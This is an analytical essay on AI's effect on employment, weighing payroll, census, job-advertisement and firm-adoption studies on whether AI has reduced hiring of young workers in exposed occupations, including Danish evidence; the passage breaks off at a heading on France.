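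The Dallas Fed, another regional bank of the Federal Reserve, found no such decline. Across 205 occupations, wage growth since late 2022 was unrelated to AI exposure. In computer systems design, one of the most exposed industries, average weekly wages rose by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally, even though employment there trailed the rest of the economy.

However, average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid workers have left. If a software company has eight experienced engineers on $150,000 and two beginners on $80,000, the average is $136,000. If the beginners leave and aren't replaced, the average rises by about 10% without anyone getting a raise. Employment of young workers has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, so this effect may explain some of the apparent wage growth in computing. Starting pay is a better guide than average pay for someone looking for a job.

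PwC's 2026 report on job advertisements, which Heer thought might be the source of Zuckerberg's claim, is more optimistic. It suggested that pay and employment were rising even in jobs that AI could automate. This doesn't necessarily contradict Azar and colleagues. If advertised pay rises by 10% in exposed jobs and 15% in others, PwC can correctly report an increase even though economists who compare the two groups find a relative loss.

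The work an advertised job involves can also change. An employer who used to want a bookkeeper to enter invoices may now offer higher pay for one who can also forecast cash flow. That suggests demand for greater capability, so PwC's data bear on Zuckerberg's argument more directly than the unemployment rate does. But advertisements only show what employers ask for, so we can't tell from them whether the employer is hiring one person where there used to be two, or whether the old bookkeeper got the new job.

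Edlich and Slok think companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Another possibility is that AI has enabled more people to do the work, which lowers pay in Autor and Thompson's model. In that case, greater individual capability would itself cause lower pay. Zuckerberg could then be right that capabilities are growing and employment is holding up, but many workers would still be worse off.

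### What productivity data can show

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises if AI automates tasks so that the same output takes fewer hours, and also if AI helps people produce more in the same hours. Productivity data therefore can't show which of the two is growing faster, but they can show whether the combined effect is large.

Workers' reports imply a productivity gain that should be just large enough to see in national statistics. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. Those savings alone average about 0.7 hours a week across all workers, or nearly 2% of a 40-hour week. If people turned all of that time into equally valuable output, national productivity would rise by about 2%. Spread over three years, this would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would matter a good deal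 for living standards but could be mistaken for an ordinary upswing.

A much larger gain would be hard to miss. Output per hour would jump if AI replaced a large share of the workforce while companies kept producing as much as before, or if most people could suddenly do far more paid work in a day. A small rise is harder to interpret, because people may use some of the saved time to check AI's output or work at an easier pace, and statisticians struggle to measure some improvements, such as better advice.

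## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Employers who need fewer people often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so if AI is taking over work, beginners should be among the first affected. The best-known study of this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They published a first version in August 2025 and a revision with newer data a year later.

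The economists use records from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million people in the US. Their main sample is a fixed set of firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They keep the set fixed so that companies joining or leaving ADP aren't counted as hiring or layoffs. They sort occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. "Exposed" means the two highest groups, which include software developers and customer service representatives. Plumbers and cleaners are in the lowest group.

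The revision reports six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
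3. The gap is growing. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.
5. The declines are in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement their work, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has diverged much less than employment.

The sixth fact conflicts with Azar and colleagues' finding of lower starting pay in exposed jobs. In the ADP data, young recruits' starting pay has no obvious relationship with exposure. ADP's base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the disagreement.

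### A 19% gap in a stable total

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. If employment in exposed occupations had grown like the rest, there would have been 110 young workers in them in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. There were 89, which is 19% fewer (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap is a fall in the number of jobs, and the other half is growth that exposed occupations missed.

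Exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group at the start, and gains elsewhere nearly offset their losses, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. The age group is also small, making up 7.4% of employment in November 2022 in the similar sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard. The table applies these percentages to a workforce of 1,000.

| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 |
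| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | 42 | 37 |
| Ages 22–25, other occupations | 32 | 35 |
| All other ages | 926 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,062 |

If the first group had kept pace, it would have 46 workers instead of 37, and the total would be 1,071. That is less than 1% higher after three and a half years, a difference few people would notice in a national jobs report. Stable overall employment is the part of Zuckerberg's claim that best fits the official statistics, but it is compatible with a serious loss of openings for beginners.

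Since the August revision, Richardson, ADP's chief economist, has reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Richardson's June figure for highly exposed jobs was a 4.3% fall, so the decline may have slowed, but one month isn't enough to tell. Across all ages, employment in highly exposed jobs was down 0.2% from a year earlier in June and up 0.1% in July.

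The dashboard's October version also has separate figures for young men and women. Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points. In the past year the difference was only 1.8 points, because young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed jobs. AI doesn't readily explain a decline in jobs such as cleaning and care work, so some of the recent weakness probably has another cause. However, the least exposed group is small, and its figures may fluctuate.

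### Automation and complementary use

The fifth fact comes closest in these data to testing Zuckerberg's claim. If AI is making people more capable and employers want more of what they can now do, employment should grow faster in occupations where people use AI to complement their work. If automation has the larger effect, employment should shrink in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

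Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare automation with augmentation using labels from Anthropic's Economic Index. They combine the labels for all the tasks in an occupation and give everyone in it the same score.

They then estimate how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varies with automation, complementary use and overall Claude use, accounting for all three at once. The table shows the percentage-point difference in growth for an occupation that scores one standard deviation higher on one of these measures. If scores follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above average scores higher than five out of six occupations. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than one time in ten if there were no real relationship.

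| Age | More automation | More complementary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5* |

The link with automation is strong for the youngest workers and weakens with age. Complementary use is associated with small gains for workers over 40 and no detectable effect for beginners. These estimates use Claude conversations from early 2025. With data from later releases, the automation estimate for the youngest workers is −8.4, and the gains for older workers are almost unchanged.

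This result partly supports Zuckerberg's view that AI can raise demand for people who work with it, but the people who seem to benefit already have decades of experience.

A small percentage gain for older workers could add more jobs than a large percentage loss among beginners removes, because there are many more older workers. In the workforce of 1,000, a 9.8% loss among 74 beginners is about seven jobs. If 450 of the others were over 40 (an invented number), a 2% gain for them would be nine jobs. However, in the same estimates, heavier Claude use of any kind is also associated with 3.7 points less growth for workers over 50, which would more than cancel their gain from complementary use. In the later data, the estimate for overall use is too imprecise to interpret. So we can't tell from the study which effect is larger across the whole workforce.

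This evidence also does not show that automation caused the declines. Bookkeepers' scores come from everyone who asks Claude about bookkeeping, including students and shop owners who do their own books. A beginner who enters invoices gets the same score as a veteran who advises on cash. The conversations date from 2025 and 2026, but the employment changes began in 2022. The work people hand over to Claude also tends to be routine, so employers may have been cutting it or sending it abroad for other reasons.

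State figures add a little support for a link between AI and the fall in young workers' employment. The Stanford economists grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in the states with the highest use, by about 19% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But those states also tend to have more technology companies, whose hiring has risen and fallen for other reasons.

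### Education, earlier trends and interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and several of their results weaken the case that AI has reduced young workers' employment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after various adjustments. The first column of results uses firms with records since 2018, and the second uses the larger set of firms with records since 2021.

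| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education matters most, as it halves the estimate in the first sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the second, where what remains could be due to chance. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates, and exposed occupations have suffered because they employ so many graduates.

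The economists reply that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks and courses teach. They treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the two ends of a range. It is also hard to compare more and less exposed occupations with similar shares of graduates, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

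Their separate results for jobs with few and many graduates give mixed support to the AI explanation. Where under 30% of workers have degrees, young employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so a problem confined to graduates can't be the full explanation. Where over 70% have degrees, young employment fell overall, but exposure made much less difference. This weakens the AI explanation, though nearly all of these jobs are fairly exposed, which leaves few low-exposure jobs for comparison.

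Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office workers could keep their jobs by working from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise, returning the groups to about where they had started by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points, which a simple return to normal does not explain.

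That seems a good answer to the claim that the whole pattern is an after-effect of the pandemic, but it doesn't show that AI caused all the declines after November 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI factors probably drove the earlier ones. This timing is to be expected, because few companies had reorganised any work around AI in 2023.

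Interest rates are the other popular explanation. The Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage companies from hiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports that Google economists made this objection soon after the first version of the study. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies or consultancies.

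According to Lichtenberg, Torsten Slok blames a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much. Beginners suffer most in such a market because they don't yet have a job to keep. This could hit exposed occupations harder, since more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. The gap also remains when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded, so the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software doesn't fully explain it.

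*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, says the economists can't yet settle whether AI is the cause. Their estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis, and these estimates are the best protection against mistaking a company's own struggles for an effect of AI.

### What government records add

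The main ADP sample has few firms with under ten employees and leaves out any firm founded after January 2021. If young people are moving to the small new companies that Zuckerberg expects, the sample would show them leaving their old jobs but not starting new ones. The pattern looks similar when the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients are still larger than the average firm.

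Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth differed by 13.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations in ADP's data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The plausible range for the survey's figure runs from 5.5 points in the same direction to 1.1 in the opposite direction. The two sources agree well on professional, information and financial services, where the differences are 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree mostly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs doing much better than the least exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the disagreement.

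The gap seems real in the white-collar industries where people worry about it most, but 19% is probably too high an estimate for the whole country.

Another check comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses administrative records linking workers to employers. The records identify people's industries but not their occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was that employers hired fewer young people, both to expand and to replace those who had left. The association with AI exposure appears in most sectors.

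Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this doesn't mean that the lost openings came back, because the rate is measured against the number of young workers employed, which can shrink. Suppose employers have 100 young workers, of whom 40% leave each year, and hire 40 replacements. If they cut hiring to 30 a year, the hiring rate first drops to 30%. With 40% still leaving each year, the group shrinks until 75 remain, when 30 leave and 30 arrive each year. The hiring rate is then 40% again, though employers still hire ten fewer young workers a year than before.

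Tucker's view on the role of interest rates falls between those of the critics and the Stanford economists. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but it doesn't seem to explain the rapid drop in hires. Tucker also sees some signs that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but this timing is hard to interpret. The first version of ChatGPT could not do most junior jobs, and employers would have needed time to build it into their work. Some may have hired less because they expected AI to improve. Something else may also have reduced hiring at about the same time. A decline that started small and grew as AI improved would have been easier to attribute to automation.

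### The same pattern after two recessions

Meng and Chen tested how unusual the recent decline is by looking for the same pattern in earlier periods. They used the same kind of administrative records as Tucker and sorted industries by their current exposure to AI. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 after the 2001 recession, after the 2008–2009 recession and in the period up to the end of 2025. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

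| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–2009 recession and after | To late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative decline | −15% | −18% | −16% |

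The last row is the young workers' gap divided by the older workers' gap. In the recent period, young employment in exposed industries is 0.87 / 1.09, or about 80%, of what it would be if it had kept pace with other industries. For older workers, the figure is about 95%, so the young workers' figure is 16% lower.

The relative decline was almost the same size in all three periods, although language models did not exist in the first two. Employers in these industries evidently can cut back on young workers for reasons other than AI. This is the strongest objection to treating the age pattern as a distinctive sign of automation.

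But the recent period had no recession, and young workers in other industries did well. In the 12-quarter periods outside the 2008–2009 recession that Meng and Chen examined, the relative change nearly always fell between an 8% decline and a 9% rise, so a 16% decline is unusual for a growing economy. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods but seem to have gained a few this time, though that gain could be chance. If AI did the junior tasks, one would expect openings for beginners to disappear while their older colleagues stayed in work.

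Still, something else these industries have in common may explain the relative decline. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the AI exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a decline at least as large as the one they found, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual standards. They also couldn't exclude interest rates as a cause.

The monthly household survey gives weaker support. Meng and Chen found almost no gap in it up to June 2025. From July 2025 to September 2026, young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations was about 12% below its 2022 level. The number of young workers in those occupations had hardly changed, but young employment elsewhere had grown by about 8%. When Meng and Chen weighted every occupation in every state equally, regardless of how many people it employed, the gap shrank to 2% and could have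 been zero.

The gap appeared late, which fits the growth in AI's abilities better than it fits the pandemic or the interest-rate rises of 2022. The estimate is 12%, but the survey includes so few young people that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Occupations with more automation also did worse in the survey than those with more complementary use, but the difference is too imprecise to confirm the fifth fact.

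### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If beginners can't find work in exposed occupations, more recent graduates may be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such an increase in the household survey for June, July and August 2026, among 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because many people finish college and start looking for work at the same time. Comparing August with April would therefore show a rise every year that could be mistaken for a crisis.

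Fairlie and Wu found no jump in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but still produced no significant rise in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 tended to be higher in occupations that people can do from home.

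This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against the Stanford findings. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a café instead, the payroll data show one fewer young programmer, but Fairlie and Wu's numbers don't change because the graduate is employed. A gap that has grown a little each year since 2023 also wouldn't appear as a jump in one summer.

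*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each college major by the exposure to AI of the jobs its past graduates took, so AI's later effect on who gets which job can't distort the scores. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went to work in lower-paying sectors.

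These results conflict less with Fairlie and Wu's than they seem to. If a fifth of graduates had these majors and nobody else was affected, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. A household survey with a small sample of recent graduates could easily miss so small a change. Most of the loss in earnings also would not show up in an unemployment rate.

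The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* objects on different grounds, concluding that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market for young people. Unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people both with and without degrees, and those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This argument is reasonable for youth unemployment in general but weaker against the payroll study, which compares young workers with each other, so a slump affecting all of them equally would cancel out.

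Together, the studies suggest that white-collar jobs exposed to AI have likely become harder for young people to get, and that AI plausibly caused part of this change. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Fewer places to learn

Whatever the cause, employment has fallen through reduced hiring. In the ADP data, both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. However, a study of California unemployment claims that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests more layoffs among exposed graduates, so the national pattern may not hold everywhere.

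Reduced hiring does less harm than layoffs to people who already have jobs, but it hurts people who don't have one yet. They have no employer to complain about, often can't claim unemployment benefits, and may never learn that a job they would have got no longer exists.

The loss of openings also affects what people will be able to do later. Meng and Chen explain that companies use junior posts to identify good workers, teach them how the company works and build a pool of candidates for promotion. The payroll study distinguishes codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, from mentors and by repeatedly handling real situations. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after an adjustment for education. Employers seem to want more tacit knowledge while hiring fewer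 junior workers, who would acquire it on the job.

Suppose an accounting firm has 20 experienced accountants. Two retire each year, and half of the firm's trainees stay long enough to replace them, so it needs four trainees a year. When AI takes over the invoices, the firm cuts its intake to three. At first nothing seems wrong, because the firm spends less on trainees and its experienced staff get more done. But once the smaller intakes reach the senior level, the firm gains an average of only one and a half experienced accountants a year while losing two, so ten years later it is five short. It can't fill the gap by hiring from competitors if they have all made the same cut.

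No single firm has much reason to prevent a shortage of experienced accountants, because training a beginner is expensive and the trainee may leave for another company. Trainees used to help cover that expense by processing invoices, but AI has made that work almost worthless. Firms may also need fewer experienced accountants, in which case there will be no shortage, but fewer jobs at every level.

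This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. The workers who seem to gain from complementary use are over 40, and they learned their trade before AI could do the easy parts. For capability to keep growing, today's beginners will have to become equally good some other way. AI tutors could help, as they did in the trial across 19 universities. But instructors designed the tools for those students, and passing an accounting exam doesn't provide the experience of explaining to a client why the books were wrong.

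## Evidence from firms that use AI and from other countries

The Stanford payroll study gives every bookkeeper the same exposure score, whether or not her employer uses AI. If AI is reducing openings for beginners, the reduction should be larger at firms that use it. Comparing these firms with others tests this directly. It also helps separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which affect both groups of firms.

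Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't shows AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, and often they wouldn't have. Early adopters tend to be larger, more technical and faster-growing, and a company that was growing before it adopted AI will probably keep growing afterwards. Firms that don't yet use AI may also stop hiring beginners because they expect it to do junior work soon, and the comparison would then miss part of the effect.

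Firms that adopt AI also affect their competitors. Suppose a town has two accounting firms with 20 staff each. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 24 people, while its rival shrinks to 12. The adopter now employs twice as many people as its rival, so AI seems to create jobs when the two firms are compared, but the town has lost four jobs.

### Adopters that hired fewer beginners

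*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements to follow junior and senior staff at about 281,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters are less than 4% of the firms but employ about 16% of the workers.

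Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters, according to the May 2026 revision of the study. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Juniors at adopters also became less likely to leave, so the decline came from reduced hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which rules out firm-wide troubles as an explanation, and again found a decline of about 9%.

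They also looked at which tasks employers list in job advertisements. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements after 2023, but tasks that used to belong to senior staff have not measurably moved into junior jobs so far. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because if AI let beginners do more advanced work, and employers valued that, some senior work should have moved down to them.

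As in Tucker's data, the decline began too soon after ChatGPT's release for automation to explain it easily. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that employers were anticipating automation, since not hiring someone is cheaper than hiring and later dismissing them, but they can't test this with their data. If they are right, the early decline reflects managers' beliefs about AI more than its actual effects, and it could reverse if those managers were too optimistic.

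Their definition of adoption is also narrow. An accounting firm where everyone uses ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for an AI specialist. This probably makes the estimated decline too small.

### Adopters that grew

Other researchers found the opposite. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that bought Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, with similar companies that didn't. Companies with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, and entry-level hires drove the increase.

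The study covers about 26,000 companies from 2018 to 2024, and its authors work at LinkedIn and GitHub. Carpanelli discusses it in an interview with Amor, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. The monthly probability of hiring an entry-level engineer was 6.6% higher at companies that adopted AI coding assistants. New engineers there also listed more non-programming skills, such as project management and knowledge of a particular industry, and no fewer programming skills. This is some of the better evidence that employers want broader capabilities from people who work with AI, though it doesn't show that AI gave anyone those capabilities.

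The hiring result is less informative than it sounds, because it measures the chance that a company hires at least one engineer in a month. A company that hires three engineers in January and none in February or March has hired in one month out of three. If it instead hires one in January and one in February, its hiring probability doubles, even though it hires fewer people.

Carpanelli was most persuaded by the finding that companies with wider use of Copilot had larger increases in hiring. But a company planning a big software project has reason both to buy more Copilot licences and to hire more engineers. In the interview, Carpanelli acknowledges that early adopters have more resources than most firms, and says the hiring result needs to be re-examined now that AI agents can complete whole coding tasks.

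Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found faster growth in a wider range of jobs. They work for Ramp, which processes business payments, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data. They combined data on AI spending and employment at 21,559 US firms up to February 2026, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, total employment was about 10% higher and entry-level employment 12% higher over the next two years than at similar firms that adopted later. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change in employment.

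Kharazian and colleagues' definition of heavy spenders may exaggerate this growth. They divide a firm's AI spending in its first three months by the number of employees it had just before. Suppose a firm with ten employees grows to an average of 15 over those months and spends $20 a month on AI for each of them. Its $300 a month counts as $30 per employee because the calculation still uses the original ten. A firm can therefore count as a heavy spender because it is growing. They also acknowledge that adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and that the gains are concentrated in the information industry.

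Employment figures also leave out freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), an earlier study of Ramp's customers by Stevens, found that after ChatGPT's release, firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers cut that spending and spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar saved. The firms' own staff may have taken over some of the freelancers' work, or the firms may have gone without it, so the ratio doesn't show that AI did the same work for 3% of the price. Even so, a firm whose growing staff work with AI can look like evidence for complementary use while people outside the firm lose work.

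### Both answers from the same firms

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how this conflict can arise. They studied 5,414 large companies that employ 38% of US programmers. When they compared companies that bought Copilot with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, adopters' technical hiring had fallen by 10.1% but their technical workforce had grown by 6.7%. Neither figure is reliable evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs, because the adopters had hired unusually many people in 2021. After a boom like that, a company has more staff than before and hires fewer new ones, even if it never uses AI.

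To get round this problem, Raymond and Dillon used companies' purchasing schedules, which affected when they adopted Copilot but had nothing to do with their hiring plans. All these companies already stored and managed their code on GitHub, and their contracts set dates for regular reviews with the supplier. New software is much easier to buy at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. The companies had fixed these dates before Copilot went on sale to large companies in January 2023, so it was more or less an accident whether a company had an early or late opportunity to buy it.

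A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a company still waiting for one. Its technical hiring had fallen from about 55 people a quarter to 51. Most companies would have made the same choice about Copilot without the review, so the whole drop must come from the minority that adopted it because of the review. Among those companies, hiring fell 29%, to about 39 people a quarter.

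The drop was largest for beginners. Companies hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, but the same number of experienced ones. They became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Departures didn't increase, and the total number of technical staff didn't detectably change. The missing hires amount to less than 0.2% of a company's workforce each quarter.

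This is the most convincing of the US studies because the companies didn't choose their review dates with AI in mind. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on hiring in other professions, such as accounting. Companies with early reviews were somewhat larger, but adjusting for size didn't change the results. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the finding that Copilot reduces openings for beginners doesn't make the company look good.

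| Study | What counts as adoption | Result for beginners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work | About 9% lower employment after six quarters |
| Baird and colleagues | Buying Copilot | 6.6% higher monthly chance of hiring an entry-level engineer |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spending at least $100 a month on AI | 12% higher employment at heavy spenders |
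| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot because of a scheduled review | About 40% fewer junior software engineers hired |

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between firms. The companies in Raymond and Dillon's study are 47 years old on average, while Ramp's customers are probably keener on technology than most firms. Established companies might hire fewer beginners while newer ones take on more, which is roughly what Zuckerberg expects. But the newer firms may also be taking customers from older ones, as in the town with two accounting firms, and nobody has yet added up the gains and losses.

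Raymond and Dillon's results also help show how much of the wider slump in junior hiring is due to AI. They attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the general downturn in that kind of work. Even at companies that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. In studies that compare occupations, this fall can easily look like an effect of AI.

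### Fewer openings or different jobs

A firm can respond to AI by hiring fewer bookkeepers or by changing what its bookkeepers do. Hampole and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied both responses at US firms between 2010 and 2023. They found that firms wanted fewer workers in an occupation when AI could do more of its tasks on average, but the drop was smaller when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few of those tasks.

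Suppose two clerks each have four tasks that take ten hours a week apiece. If AI takes over two of the first clerk's tasks completely, she can move 20 hours to the two she still has to do herself. If AI does half the work in each of the second clerk's tasks, she also gains 20 hours, but she has no untouched task to spend them on. Both jobs would have an average exposure score of 50%, which would hide this difference. Across whole firms, the effects on employment were modest, but most of the period studied came before ChatGPT, so this result mainly concerns older and narrower kinds of AI.

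*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether AI could greatly speed them up. By this measure, the average exposure of advertised work to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

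From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, for example by looking for an electrician instead of a bookkeeper. Another 39.5% came from changes in the work described for similar jobs, for example when a firm still wants a bookkeeper but no longer mentions invoices. The rest came from the two changes happening together. Advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs explained 71% of the decline for senior jobs, while both changes contributed for junior jobs.

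Wang and colleagues don't observe which employers use AI, so other causes could explain part of the pattern. Technology companies advertised many jobs in 2021 and early 2022 and far fewer afterwards, which would by itself have moved hiring away from exposed jobs. That objection is weaker for the changes within similar jobs, which suggest that employers are giving people different work. But an advertisement that no longer mentions invoices doesn't necessarily list anything more difficult instead.

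### Denmark: a fall in youth employment that adopters don't explain

The best records of who uses AI come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office, which can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox and link the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. Their late-2024 survey reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks.

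Using AI chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and the result is the same for people who use chatbots every day.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots than at others, even where the employer also provides its own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms' adoption of AI isn't driving the decline. This is strong evidence against the simplest account of displacement, in which an employer adopts AI and then needs fewer beginners.

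This evidence doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause. About 40% of workers in the comparison workplaces had used chatbots on the job, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. Employers without AI may also have held back on hiring because they expected to use it later. The records end in December 2024, when companies were mostly using chatbots that answer questions, not agents that carry out long tasks. Raymond and Dillon followed companies only six months longer, but they studied a tool built specifically for writing code, which is a large part of a junior programmer's job.

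The Danish survey also contains some of the best evidence for growing individual capability. About 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, and this rose to about 17% where employers promoted its use. The new tasks included checking AI's output and working out how to fit AI into the firm's routines. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other work, which may be one reason hours didn't fall.

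Chatbot users were also more likely than similar workers to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, often moving into IT support or office work. The difference is about 4% of a full-time job per user, or roughly one extra move for every 25 users. The earnings of users who moved grew by 12 percentage points more than those of other workers. If one user in 25 gains 12%, the average user gains about 0.5%, which is too little for the study to detect.

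Zuckerberg could reasonably cite these people, who seem to have used AI to get into better-paid work that was previously closed to them. But ambitious workers may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs, and people who change jobs often get a raise whether or not they use AI.

### France: less hiring and less leaving

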